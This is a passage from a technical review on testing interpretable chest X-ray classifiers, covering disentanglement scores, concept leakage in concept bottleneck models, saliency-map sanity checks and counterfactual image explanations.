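Researchers disagree about how to score rotated codes, such as the mixtures $u$ and $v$ of lung size and heart size that a variational autoencoder can learn. Both mixtures are equally important for both sizes, so disentanglement and completeness are 0, while informativeness is perfect. Eastwood and Williams consider the disentanglement and completeness scores invalid if the data can't determine the rotation, and Carbonneau and colleagues think a good score should not penalize rotation. For readable features, the penalty seems right, because a doctor looks at one latent variable at a time and gains nothing from knowing that some rotation would make the code readable.

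Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues proved that when all three scores are 1, each latent variable is a copy of one true factor, though the variables may be in a different order and on a different, possibly uneven, scale. The proof assumes that the model has as many latent variables as there are factors, and that the importance measure gives zero only to variables that the probe ignores. The scores thus measure how close a trained model comes to the result proved in identifiability theorems.

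### The mutual information gap and the FactorVAE score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed a score that needs no probe. The mutual information $I(z;v)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the latent variable $z$ reduces the uncertainty about the factor $v$. The mutual information gap compares the most informative latent variable for each factor, $z_{(1)}$, with the second most informative, $z_{(2)}$:

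$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_k) - I(z_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

$H(v_k)$ is the total uncertainty about the factor. If lung size falls into four equally common groups, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the most informative latent variable supplies 1.5 bits and the second supplies 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2, or 0.6. For $u$ and $v$ the gap is zero, because they are equally informative about each size.

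But the gap doesn't measure whether the best latent variable also follows other factors. If a single "body size" variable supplies 1.5 bits about the lungs and 1.5 bits about the heart, and the other variables supply nothing, the gap is 0.75 for both factors. This is a better score than in the first example, although the model can't distinguish a large heart from large lungs. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this failure in a simple dataset. The gap also depends only on the top two variables, so a factor copied into two latent variables can get the same score as one copied into four. Carbonneau and colleagues found that both cases scored 0.

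The FactorVAE score, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, uses batches of images that share the true value of one factor:

1. Pick a factor, such as lung size, and generate a batch of images in which it is fixed and everything else varies at random.
2. Encode the images and compute each latent variable's variance within the batch, divided by its variance over the whole dataset.
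3. Note which latent variable varied least.
4. Repeat for many batches, and assign each latent variable to the factor that was fixed most often when it varied least.

In symbols, the latent variable noted for batch $b$ is

$$i_b = \arg\min_i \frac{\mathrm{Var}_b(z_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)}$$

and the score is the share of batches in which the factor assigned to $i_b$ is the one that was fixed.

The FactorVAE score can be perfect even when every latent variable is badly mixed. Let lung size $a$ and heart size $b$ be independent with a variance of 1, and let the two latent variables be $0.6a+0.4b$ and $0.4a+0.6b$. Holding lung size fixed leaves 31% of the first variable's variance and 69% of the second's, and holding heart size fixed swaps these percentages. In large batches, the variable with the smaller remaining share therefore always identifies the fixed factor, so the score is 1. Eastwood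 and Williams' disentanglement score for the same code, with a linear probe, is 0.03. Sepliarskaia and colleagues found a perfect FactorVAE score for a mixed code with three factors. The score is also hard to use with X-rays, because nobody can collect batches of films from patients who all have the same lungs but randomly assigned hearts.

The choice of score affects which model looks best. Carbonneau and colleagues trained variational autoencoders with 36 different settings on each of two image collections, Cars3D and SmallNORB, and ranked them by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were nearly reversed. They recommend Eastwood and Williams' three scores with a random forest as the best all-round choice, partly because these scores stay correct when most of the factors behind an image are unmeasured, whereas some others drop. This advantage is especially relevant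 to X-rays. The main drawbacks are that random forests need careful tuning and a lot of data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* used 10,000 images to train its probes and 5,000 to test them.

### Substitutes for ground truth

All these scores require the true factor values, which don't come with a chest X-ray. Kim and Mnih wrote that looking at traversals was the only viable option for such data, and the X-ray studies of variational autoencoders did that. Harkness and colleagues also made maps of the pixels that changed most during a traversal. These maps show where a feature acts, but a bright band along the edge of the heart could mean that the heart became wider, paler or blurrier.

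Synthetic image sets include Shapes3D, which contains computer-drawn objects in a room, and MPI3D, which contains images of a robot arm holding an object. In both sets, every factor is known exactly, and every combination of factors is equally common. They are useful for testing whether a method can separate factors at all, as Taeb and colleagues did with CLAP, but they can't show whether a particular model trained on X-rays has separated the heart from the lungs. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets of this kind.

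Artificial X-rays computed from CT scans are useful for testing learned features against ground truth, because they show real anatomy with a known lung volume. But they lack some of the differences between scanners and wards that cause problems in real X-ray collections.

Segmentation software can automatically outline the heart and lungs and measure heart width, chest width and lung area on thousands of films, enough to train a random forest. The measurements come from the same film that the model is given, so breath and posture are identical. A radiologist could also repeat the measurements by hand, which makes them the most direct test of whether a feature is readable.

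The software's outlines contain mistakes, however. Random mistakes lower a good feature's score, but a bad feature can score well if it makes the same mistakes as the software. For example, if fluid hides the bottom of a lung, the software may end its outline at the fluid, and a feature that also stops there would appear accurate. Checking a few hundred outlines by hand, especially on films of very ill patients, would show how often the software makes this kind of mistake.

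**Lung volume from CT.** A CT scan of the same patient gives a measurement that doesn't depend on the film. But breath and posture differ between the scan and the X-ray, which limits the score that even a perfect feature can reach. Suppose lung volume varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.2 liters, and breath and posture add an unrelated difference of 0.6 liters between film and scan. A feature that measured the lungs on the film perfectly would then explain only

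$$\frac{1.2^2}{1.2^2+0.6^2} = 0.80$$

of the variation in the CT volume. The numbers are illustrative, but differences of this kind seem to explain much of the error in the lung-volume estimates of Sogancioglu and colleagues.

If a feature matches the outline on the X-ray but not the CT scan, it describes the film correctly, but the film doesn't show the patient's anatomy accurately, as happens with the cardiothoracic ratio. Patients who get a CT scan are also not typical of those who get an X-ray, so a feature could match CT in them and do worse in other patients.

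For findings such as consolidation or a partial collapse of the lung, the reference has to be a radiologist's judgment. Radiologists often disagree about partial collapse, so a low score could mean that either the feature or the labels are wrong. Several radiologists should label each film without seeing the model's output or the radiology report, and a study should publish how well they agree with each other alongside how well the model agrees with them.

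Automatic outlines checked by hand seem to be the best main reference for lung size and heart width. CT is the better reference if the claim is about the patient's organs and not just the X-ray image.

### The heart-chest ratio experiment

Gyawali, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Disentangling and Self-Ensembling over Stochastic Latent Space*, made an early attempt to connect the latent variables of a chest X-ray model with a known measurement. They trained a variational autoencoder without labels on frontal CheXpert films, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. They then trained a second network to predict 14 conditions from the latent variables, using 100 to 500 labeled films per condition.

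For each latent variable, the researchers asked how well it captured the ratio of heart width to chest width and how useful it was for detecting cardiomegaly. They tested its usefulness in two ways:

- They trained a classifier to separate films with cardiomegaly from films with no finding, using that latent variable alone. They used 500 films for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.
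- They removed the latent variable, retrained the second network, and recorded how far the AUROC for cardiomegaly fell.

Both tests gave the expected result. The better a latent variable captured the ratio, the better it detected cardiomegaly on its own and the more the AUROC fell without it.

The first test is similar to measuring informativeness. The second gives some evidence about completeness, because removing one latent variable would have had little effect if another had carried the same information about the heart. Neither test measures disentanglement, so the best variable may also have varied with lung size or the patient's build.

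The evidence is also weaker than it could have been. The paper shows the relationship only as curves, gives no correlation coefficient, and doesn't explain how the researchers assessed how well a variable captured the cardiothoracic ratio. Some link was almost guaranteed because "cardiomegaly" on a film means a high ratio. The X-ray view could also have contributed, since a latent variable that distinguished portable films from others would tend to track the ratio and to separate cardiomegaly from "no finding". Repeating the tests within a single view would rule this out.

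Gyawali and colleagues also found that removing latent variables that barely changed from film to film lowered the average AUROC over the 14 conditions from 0.670 to 0.658. They suggest that signs of disease are hidden by larger differences between patients, such as the shape of the torso. A feature can therefore contribute to a diagnosis even if its traversal shows almost no change.

### When the true factors are correlated

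In Shapes3D and MPI3D the factors are independent, but heart and lung size are correlated in patients. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study the effect of such correlations. In one experiment, they selected training images from Shapes3D so that larger objects tended to be seen from a larger angle. They scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the learned code, with higher scores meaning more mixing.

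Size and angle scored 0.38 under the strongest correlation, compared with 0.09 for a typical pair of uncorrelated factors. Their score fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as the correlation weakened, and was 0.08 without any correlation. The effect was smaller in MPI3D, where the correlated pair scored 0.20 under the strongest correlation and other pairs scored 0.16.

One latent variable changed size and angle together, and another changed size relative to angle, much like the mixtures $u$ and $v$.

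Träuble and colleagues explain that this happens because the usual prior treats the latent variables as independent. A model with separate variables for heart size and lung size would therefore generate huge lungs with a tiny heart far more often than they occur in real patients. A code that mixes the two sizes can match the real distribution better. The researchers proved that under such a prior, a model that fits correlated data perfectly must mix the factors, so more training images won't solve the problem.

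An overall disentanglement score can hide a pair of factors that a model has mixed. Shapes3D has six factors, which make fifteen pairs, so one mixed pair has little effect on the average. The model with the best disentanglement score out of 180 still mixed size and angle. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that its method's disentanglement score on Shapes3D fell only from 0.837 to about 0.80 when up to three pairs of factors were correlated. This is encouraging, but the paper gives only overall scores for this test, so it is hard to tell whether the method separated the correlated pairs, which are the ones that matter.

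Träuble and colleagues used only 100 labeled images to fit a linear formula that recovered the two factors from the two mixed latent variables. This reduced the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the next strongest. Doing the same for an X-ray model would require measuring the heart and lungs on about 100 films. The formula won't work if more than two latent variables are mixed or if the relationship is far from linear.

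**Correlations in the test images.** Correlated factors also distort the scores. Suppose heart and lung size have a correlation of 0.6 and a code contains only lung size. A probe can still predict heart size with an $R^2$ of 0.6², or 0.36, so the code appears to partly encode heart size. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) demonstrates this effect in simulations.

The same paper describes a problem with listing the cardiothoracic ratio as a separate factor alongside heart width and chest width. The ratio can be calculated from the two widths, so a code that contains both loses no information by leaving it out. But all the scores in the study penalized this kind of omission as if the code had lost an independent factor. The reference list should therefore contain the two widths or the ratio, but not all three.

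One solution is to break the correlation in the test set. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains models on correlated images and scores them on uncorrelated ones. With X-rays, researchers could group the test films by lung area and choose equal numbers with wide and narrow hearts from each group. A pure lung-size feature would then no longer predict heart width. This requires many films, and the unusual combinations may introduce new correlations. Patients with small lungs and a wide heart are more likely to have heart failure, so a feature that responds to fluid could be mistaken for a heart-width feature.

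The other solution is to allow for the correlation. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an impurity score for concept models, which compares how well the learned concepts predict the true ones with how well the true concepts predict each other. If an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs often occur together, a good learned "enlarged heart" concept should predict fluid exactly as well as a truly enlarged heart does. The score is 0 if the learned concepts contain no extra information about other concepts and 1 in the worst case.

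### Concept accuracy and base rates

When the features are yes-or-no findings, researchers often report concept accuracy, the share of concepts the model gets right. This figure means little without the base rates, as a study of sheep shows. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a concept bottleneck model to estimate pain from photographs of sheep's faces. The model first classifies the state of each ear, eye and nose, then predicts the pain level from those states.

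The model's concept accuracy was 0.801, but always answering "ear flat, eye open, nose shallow-U" would have scored 0.869, because most sheep in the photographs look like that. The researchers therefore also computed balanced recall, the average share of each state that was correctly identified, with rare and common states counting equally. The model scored 0.563 on this measure. The constant answer scored 0.429, because it identifies three of the seven states that were common enough to test and misses the other four.

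| State | Number labeled | Share within its region | Recognized by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose shallow-U | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose shallow-V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% |

The model's whole shortfall against the constant answer comes from the noses, where the model was right about 26% of the time and the constant answer 89%. On ears and eyes together, the model was right about 91% of the time and the constant answer 86%. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán see the shortfall as a sensible trade, in which the model gives up a little accuracy on common states to find the rare ones that indicate pain. Their figures suggest instead that there was no trade and that the model had learned to read ears and eyes but not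 noses, which neither 0.801 nor 0.563 shows.

Recall can also mislead when it is reported without the number of false alarms. The researchers point out that the model recognized shallow-V noses at 3.5 times their base rate, but a model that called every nose a shallow V would recognize all of them. The result for rotated ears is more convincing. The model found 42 of the 80 rotated ears and misread only about 19 of the 762 flat ones, so it can't have found the rotated ones just by guessing "rotated" often.

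The study also shows why measuring accuracy on the final diagnosis can't replace checking the concepts. When the researchers trained the same model without labels for the states, concept accuracy fell to 0.109, but the model predicted pain about as well as before. Its eight internal scores still had names such as "ear flat", but the names didn't describe what the scores measured.

Chest X-rays have the same imbalance, which also made CLAP's accuracy hard to interpret. Reporting an AUROC for each concept avoids this problem. So does reporting each concept's sensitivity (the share of films with the finding that the model detects) and specificity (the share of films without it that the model correctly labels as negative).

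### A checking procedure

For a chest X-ray model with features such as "lung size" and "heart width", the checks could run in this order:

1. **Define the features.** Before training, write down how a person would measure each one on the film. Leave out quantities that follow from others on the list.
2. **Test the reference.** Have two radiologists measure or label the same few hundred films, and compare the automatic outlines with their results. Their disagreement shows how high a score a good feature can be expected to reach.
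3. **Test the method on synthetic images.** Include a version in which two factors are correlated as strongly as heart and lung size are in patients. A method that fails here is unlikely to work on X-rays.
4. **Measure informativeness on new patients.** If the code doesn't predict lung size, its disentanglement score is meaningless.
5. **Measure disentanglement and completeness.** Use a random forest, publish the whole table of importances, and repeat the calculation with the true values shuffled between films to see what score chance produces.
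6. **Break the correlations.** Score the features again on films chosen so that heart width and lung size are unrelated, and separately for standing and portable films.
7. **Compare each yes-or-no concept with a constant answer.** Report missed findings and false alarms for each concept.
8. **Measure the traversals.** Run the segmentation software on the images that the decoder draws. As the "heart width" variable rises, the measured heart should widen steadily while the lungs stay the same.
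9. **Repeat with new random starts and at a second hospital.** Give the range of scores, because a single good run may be luck.

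## Testing whether the prediction rests on the readable features

A model can display a correct measurement of the heart and still base its diagnosis on something else. Nothing in an ordinary network prevents this. It also happens in concept bottleneck models, even though their second stage receives only the concept scores.

### How a concept score can carry the diagnosis

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a single concept, "opacity". Take a group of patients who all have an opacity on the film, half of whom have pneumonia. The true concept is "present" for everyone, so it can't separate the two halves. But the first stage outputs a probability $\hat c$. If that probability is 0.71 for the patients with pneumonia and 0.69 for the others, the second stage can compute

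$$p = \sigma\big(400(\hat c - 0.70)\big)$$

and get 0.98 for the first half and 0.02 for the second. A radiologist would see an opacity score of about 0.7 in every case and have no reason to object. This is leakage: the decimals carry the diagnosis, and the concept's name no longer describes what the score transmits.

Joint training, which adjusts both stages at once, encourages this trick. Compared with giving everyone 0.70, the split raises the average concept penalty by only 0.0001, while the average diagnosis penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.02. At these scores, the weight $\lambda$ on the concept penalty would have to exceed 6,000 before the split increased the total penalty. The network can use anything in the image that separates the two halves, whether a real sign of pneumonia missing from the concept list or the lettering of a particular ward.

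In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for leakage on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of an arthritis grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42). The single concept score evidently contained most of what the network had extracted from the X-ray. When the researchers trained the two stages separately, the errors rose to roughly those of the predictor given the true value, which suggested that separate training prevents leakage.

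The prediction doesn't rest on the readable features, at least when the second stage learns from the first stage's probabilities. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from the collection and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. A second network then used those two probabilities to decide whether a digit was odd or even. It should have been right 50% of the time but was right 69% of the time. The probabilities vary with how far an image lies from the network's boundary between yes and no, so they carry information about the image's general appearance even if the concept is irrelevant. A large weight on a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters for the disease.

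Leakage gets worse when the concept list is incomplete, as chest X-ray lists nearly always are. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present. The true values of two concepts allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because when only one of the two is present, the label depends on the third. A jointly trained model with scores for only those two concepts reached 0.999.

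### Removing leakage and measuring it

The simplest remedy is to round each concept's probability to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. In the opacity example, 0.69 and 0.71 both become 1, so the difference disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Accuracy was high with probabilities but fell to about 0.5, as expected, with rounded concepts.

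Rounding each concept score to yes or no discards the model's uncertainty, so a doubtful opacity counts as much as an obvious one. The rounded scores can also still carry information beyond the concepts they name. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can describe the data surprisingly well. Seventeen yes-or-no concepts, the number of concepts in XpertXAI, allow 131,072 combinations. Two other remedies failed in their experiments. Adding an unlabeled slot for whatever the list lacked didn't keep unrelated information out of the named concepts, and the slot often failed to pick up the missing concept. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated failed because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

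Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring leakage directly in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Their main score compares how much the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ and the true concept $c_i$ reveal about the diagnosis $y$:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. In the opacity example, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the diagnosis, the predicted concept gives 1 bit, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, so the score is 1. A second score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true labels do.

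Both scores stayed close to zero for models with rounded, separately trained concepts, but the older impurity score did not. Leakage rose when the concept penalty was weak, when the concept list was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons), and when the second stage was too simple for the real relationship (in 7 of 9). A weighted sum is the most readable second stage, but it can be too simple. If the true rule is "consolidation matters only without heart failure", a weighted sum can't express it, so training pushes the missing part of the rule into the concept scores.

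The score would need careful interpretation on chest X-rays because the "true" concepts usually come from reports that omit many visible findings. A network that detects these omitted findings could predict the diagnosis better than the labels do, and the score would count the difference as leakage. It would also miss information that appears only when several concepts are combined, since it examines one concept at a time.

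Some recent models bypass their concepts in a simpler way. They multiply an image code $x$ by one table of weights to get concept scores, then multiply those scores by a second table to get the diagnosis. The result, $W_2W_1x$, is the same as multiplying $x$ by a single table. If there are at least as many concepts as numbers in the code, the second table can undo the first, whatever the concepts are called. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings of letters, and it still classified over 85% of everyday photographs correctly. They prevent the two tables from merging by adding a nonlinear step between the image code and the concepts. The concept scores remain continuous, though, so the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described is still possible. Any developer could easily test a model by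 retraining it with nonsense concepts. If accuracy barely falls, the concept names do not explain the model's diagnoses.

### Correcting a concept and watching the diagnosis

An intervention sets a concept to its true value. It is useful in patient care and also works as a test. In the opacity example, a radiologist confirms that the opacity is there, and the program changes the score from 0.69 to 1. This should barely change the prediction, because the model had already detected the opacity, but the probability of pneumonia jumps from 0.02 to practically 1.

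Parisini and colleagues found the same failure in one of two models trained on pictures of simple objects. The models differed only in the weight of the concept penalty. Both had perfect accuracy (1.000) for the concepts and for the task, so no standard accuracy score would have distinguished them. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. Every predicted concept was already on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement changed the exact values but not whether each concept was classed as present or absent.

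A failed intervention test is strong evidence of leakage, provided the second stage is flexible enough to use the true concepts. Passing the test shows only that the second stage responds to the concept in the right direction, and the diagnosis may also depend on other information. For example, concept embedding models give each concept two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Their training randomly corrects some of the concepts, as the test does. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the list a correction selects had learned to carry more information about the label than the list it replaces. Part of the improvement after a correction can therefore be leakage.

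Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) is less concerned about leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage must be inaccurate, and nobody will use it. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the list and leaves each concept's own information in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong predictions made with all concepts set to their true values.

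The main experiment used photographs of birds. A model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers identified 73% of the species, compared with 48% for a strict model that had only the concepts. The first model recognized the concepts as well as the strict model did, and its accuracy rose when the researcher corrected them. Of its five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were on concepts that also had one of the strict model's five largest weights. Two strict models with different random starts had an average of 4.5 in common.

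This refutes the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but it doesn't show that the prediction rests on the concepts. Most of the 25-point gain presumably comes from the 500 unnamed numbers, since hundreds of small weights can have a larger combined effect than five large ones. In a chest X-ray model, those numbers could encode which hospital the image came from. Espinosa Zarlenga regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general and leaves them aside, which is reasonable for a paper about leakage but not for a hospital choosing a classifier. In another experiment in the paper, an otherwise opaque network with no concept labels for its internal scores responded to corrections after training with the same penalty.

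A more direct check for a concept-based model is to fix all the concepts at their true values and feed in different patients' X-rays. The diagnosis can't change in a strict bottleneck, where it depends only on the concepts. If the model also uses unnamed numbers, the size of any change shows how much of the decision the concepts don't explain.

### Concepts read from the wrong place

An intervention changes the concept scores directly, so it can't show what in the image produced them. A model may give "enlarged heart" a high score because the X-ray shows a pacemaker, and correcting that score will still change the prediction as expected.

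To test whether a score depends on the feature it names, researchers cover part of the image. Covering the heart should change the score for "enlarged heart", and covering a shoulder should not. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran this test on images of birds and everyday objects in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). For birds, covering the body part that a concept referred to changed its score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could predict a tail's color even when a black patch covered the tail, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. The gap was wider for everyday objects, at 0.144 against 0.095.

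Concepts became more stable when the training images showed them in many combinations, because the model could then learn which part of the image belonged to which concept. Chest X-rays offer little of this variety, since very ill patients tend to have an enlarged heart, fluid and a tube all at once.

The masking that Sourget and colleagues applied to the lungs could also test individual X-ray concepts. The choice of region matters because covering the outer edges of the lungs, for example, should affect the cardiothoracic ratio, which depends on the width of the chest as well as the heart. A black box can also change a score simply because nothing like it appears in the training data. Even if a concept passes, the test locates the source of its score only roughly, since the score may depend on the width of the heart or on a wire lying across it.

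In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used heat maps instead of masks. They began with pictures of three playing cards, with each card as a concept. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance in the maps fell on the right card for most concepts. When the same cards always appeared together, the maps usually did not separate them. They then trained models on CheXpert with 13 findings as concepts and compared the maps with radiologists' outlines. Even for the best concept, just under 40% of the relevance fell inside the outline.

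That figure can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the outline. If an outline covers a quarter of the film, 25% of randomly scattered relevance would fall inside it. The shares of positive and negative relevance inside the outlines were also almost the same, which would be odd if the maps distinguish evidence for a finding from evidence against it. The problem may be with the concepts or with the maps.

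### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Most classifiers in use have no concepts to correct, so a post-hoc explanation is all their users can get. Grad-CAM, the best-known heat map, starts from the last grid of the network, which in a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the value of filter $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $s$ the score for a condition before its conversion to a probability. Grad-CAM works in three steps:

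1. Calculate how much $s$ would change if $A_k(i,j)$ rose slightly, and average this over the 49 cells. The result is the filter's importance, $\alpha_k$.
2. In each cell, multiply every filter's value by its importance and add up the products.
3. Set negative sums to zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the film and color it.

In symbols, the map is

$$M(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

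Suppose there are only two filters, with importances 2 and −1. A cell with values 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and turns red. A cell with values 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which becomes 0. The second cell counted against the disease, but on the map it looks the same as a cell that had no effect.

For a ResNet-50, the sums before step 3 break down the score exactly. The score is a weighted sum of grid averages, so the 49 cell values add up to $s$ minus the final layer's constant. In this sense Grad-CAM is faithful, but only from the last grid onward. Earlier layers mix information from a wide area into each cell, so a marker at the edge of the film could raise the value of a cell over the lung. Location is also only part of the answer when the relevant difference is in tissue texture, as *GANterfactual* (2022) points out.

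### Testing heat maps

A 2018 test made researchers suspicious of heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Grad-CAM's maps and simple gradient maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same pictures after the upper layers were randomized, much as an edge detector would.

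Furby and colleagues applied Guided Grad-CAM to CheXpert, so their figure of 40% may partly reflect where X-rays have sharp edges. Passing the randomization test is a minimum requirement, because it shows that the map depends on the network's weights but not that the highlighted region drove the prediction.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied the weight-randomization test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They evaluated eight saliency methods on two sets of images, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. They also checked whether the maps located the disease, whether retraining the same network gave similar maps, and whether a different network did. Every method failed at least one of the four checks. Five failed the randomization test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia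 images. For locating a pneumothorax, the maps' area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.024 to 0.224. A network trained to outline the disease scored 0.404.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven methods located disease significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes, as expected from a 7 by 7 grid. Grad-CAM did better on films where the classifier was more confident. Heat maps also did badly in the 2025 lung cancer study by Rafferty and colleagues.

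Comparing a map with a radiologist's outline cannot establish whether the map is faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier detects pneumothorax by finding the chest drain. A faithful map would highlight the drain and score badly, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the collapsed lung would score well. A poor match can therefore mean either that the map misrepresents what the classifier used or that the classifier used the wrong evidence. A good match shows that the map is plausible, but a plausible map that is unfaithful is dangerous because it can hide the classifier's reliance on the drain.

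### Altering an X-ray until the prediction flips

A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray would have to look for the classifier to change its prediction. The radiologist sees the same chest with a larger or smaller heart, rather than the original image with a red patch over the heart.

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*. A network takes an X-ray and a target score, and draws a new X-ray. Training imposes three requirements:

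- The new image must look real. A second network learns to tell drawn X-rays from real ones, and the first learns to fool it.
- The classifier, which stays unchanged, must give the new image the target score.
- Reversing the change must restore the original film, including its anatomy and any devices.

The system raises the target in steps of 0.1 to produce a series of images from healthy to diseased. On MIMIC-CXR, its images flipped the classifier's prediction in 91% of cases for cardiomegaly, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for edema. CycleGAN, an image generator trained without using the classifier, produced more realistic X-rays but flipped the prediction in only 43% to 57% of cases.

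The researchers then tested whether the images changed in medically sensible ways. They used segmentation software to measure the cardiothoracic ratio before and after each change. On average, the ratio rose when the system turned a normal film into one that the classifier scored as cardiomegaly, and fell when the system did the reverse. For pleural effusion, they used a separate detector to examine the angle between the diaphragm and the chest wall, which fluid makes blunt, and the angle also changed as expected. All the differences were highly significant.

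The direction of the change is convincing, but its size is unreliable. In the paper's example, the cardiomegaly score rises from 0.04 to 0.98 while the measured ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.34. A ratio of 0.20 would mean a heart less than 6 cm wide in a 28 cm chest, and 0.34 is far below the usual threshold of 0.5 for cardiomegaly. The software must have misjudged the outlines, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measurements are inaccurate.

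A counterfactual image can show a larger heart even if the classifier ignores heart size. The drawing network learns what films with high scores typically look like. If patients with large hearts often have pacemakers and the classifier responds only to the pacemaker, the network may still draw a larger heart, because large hearts are typical of those films. In the edema example, the heart grew and the lungs became hazier. A counterfactual image therefore shows several changes that together flip the classifier's answer. Finding out which one matters requires altering a single feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did in 2020 when they swapped the left/right markers.

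The detector found a pacemaker again in only 52% of the altered images. A pacemaker might be missing because the classifier had used it as evidence of disease, or because the network draws small objects badly.

Singla and colleagues also used the difference between the healthy and diseased versions as a heat map, and tested it by deletion. A program paints over the highlighted pixels and records how quickly the classifier's score falls. A lower value means a faster fall and a better map. Their maps scored 0.023 for effusion, against 0.058 for Grad-CAM. For cardiomegaly the two were almost equal (0.040 and 0.045), and for edema Grad-CAM was better (0.035 against 0.083). Deletion comes closer to testing faithfulness than comparing a map with a radiologist's outline does, because it tests the classifier's behavior instead of the radiologist's expectations.

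Changes to an image can also flip a classifier's answer without showing any recognizable sign of disease. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Machine Learning Models using Conditional Counterfactual Generation*, Martinsson (2026) trained a simpler image generator to change the output of a CheXpert classifier. The generator learned to add such changes, called adversarial patterns. A second model that worked on the generator's compressed code made the images somewhat more interpretable. The share of flipped answers therefore can't show whether a classifier relies on readable features unless someone also checks what changed in the images.

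### Physicians name the changes

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) carried out the most thorough audit of this kind in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. They generated pairs of images that looked alike but received different predictions, and dermatologists described the medically meaningful differences. This produced a list of named features, which is more specific than a heat map.

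The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists use too. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of the photograph. Color balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it could give the same lesion a different score in another clinic.

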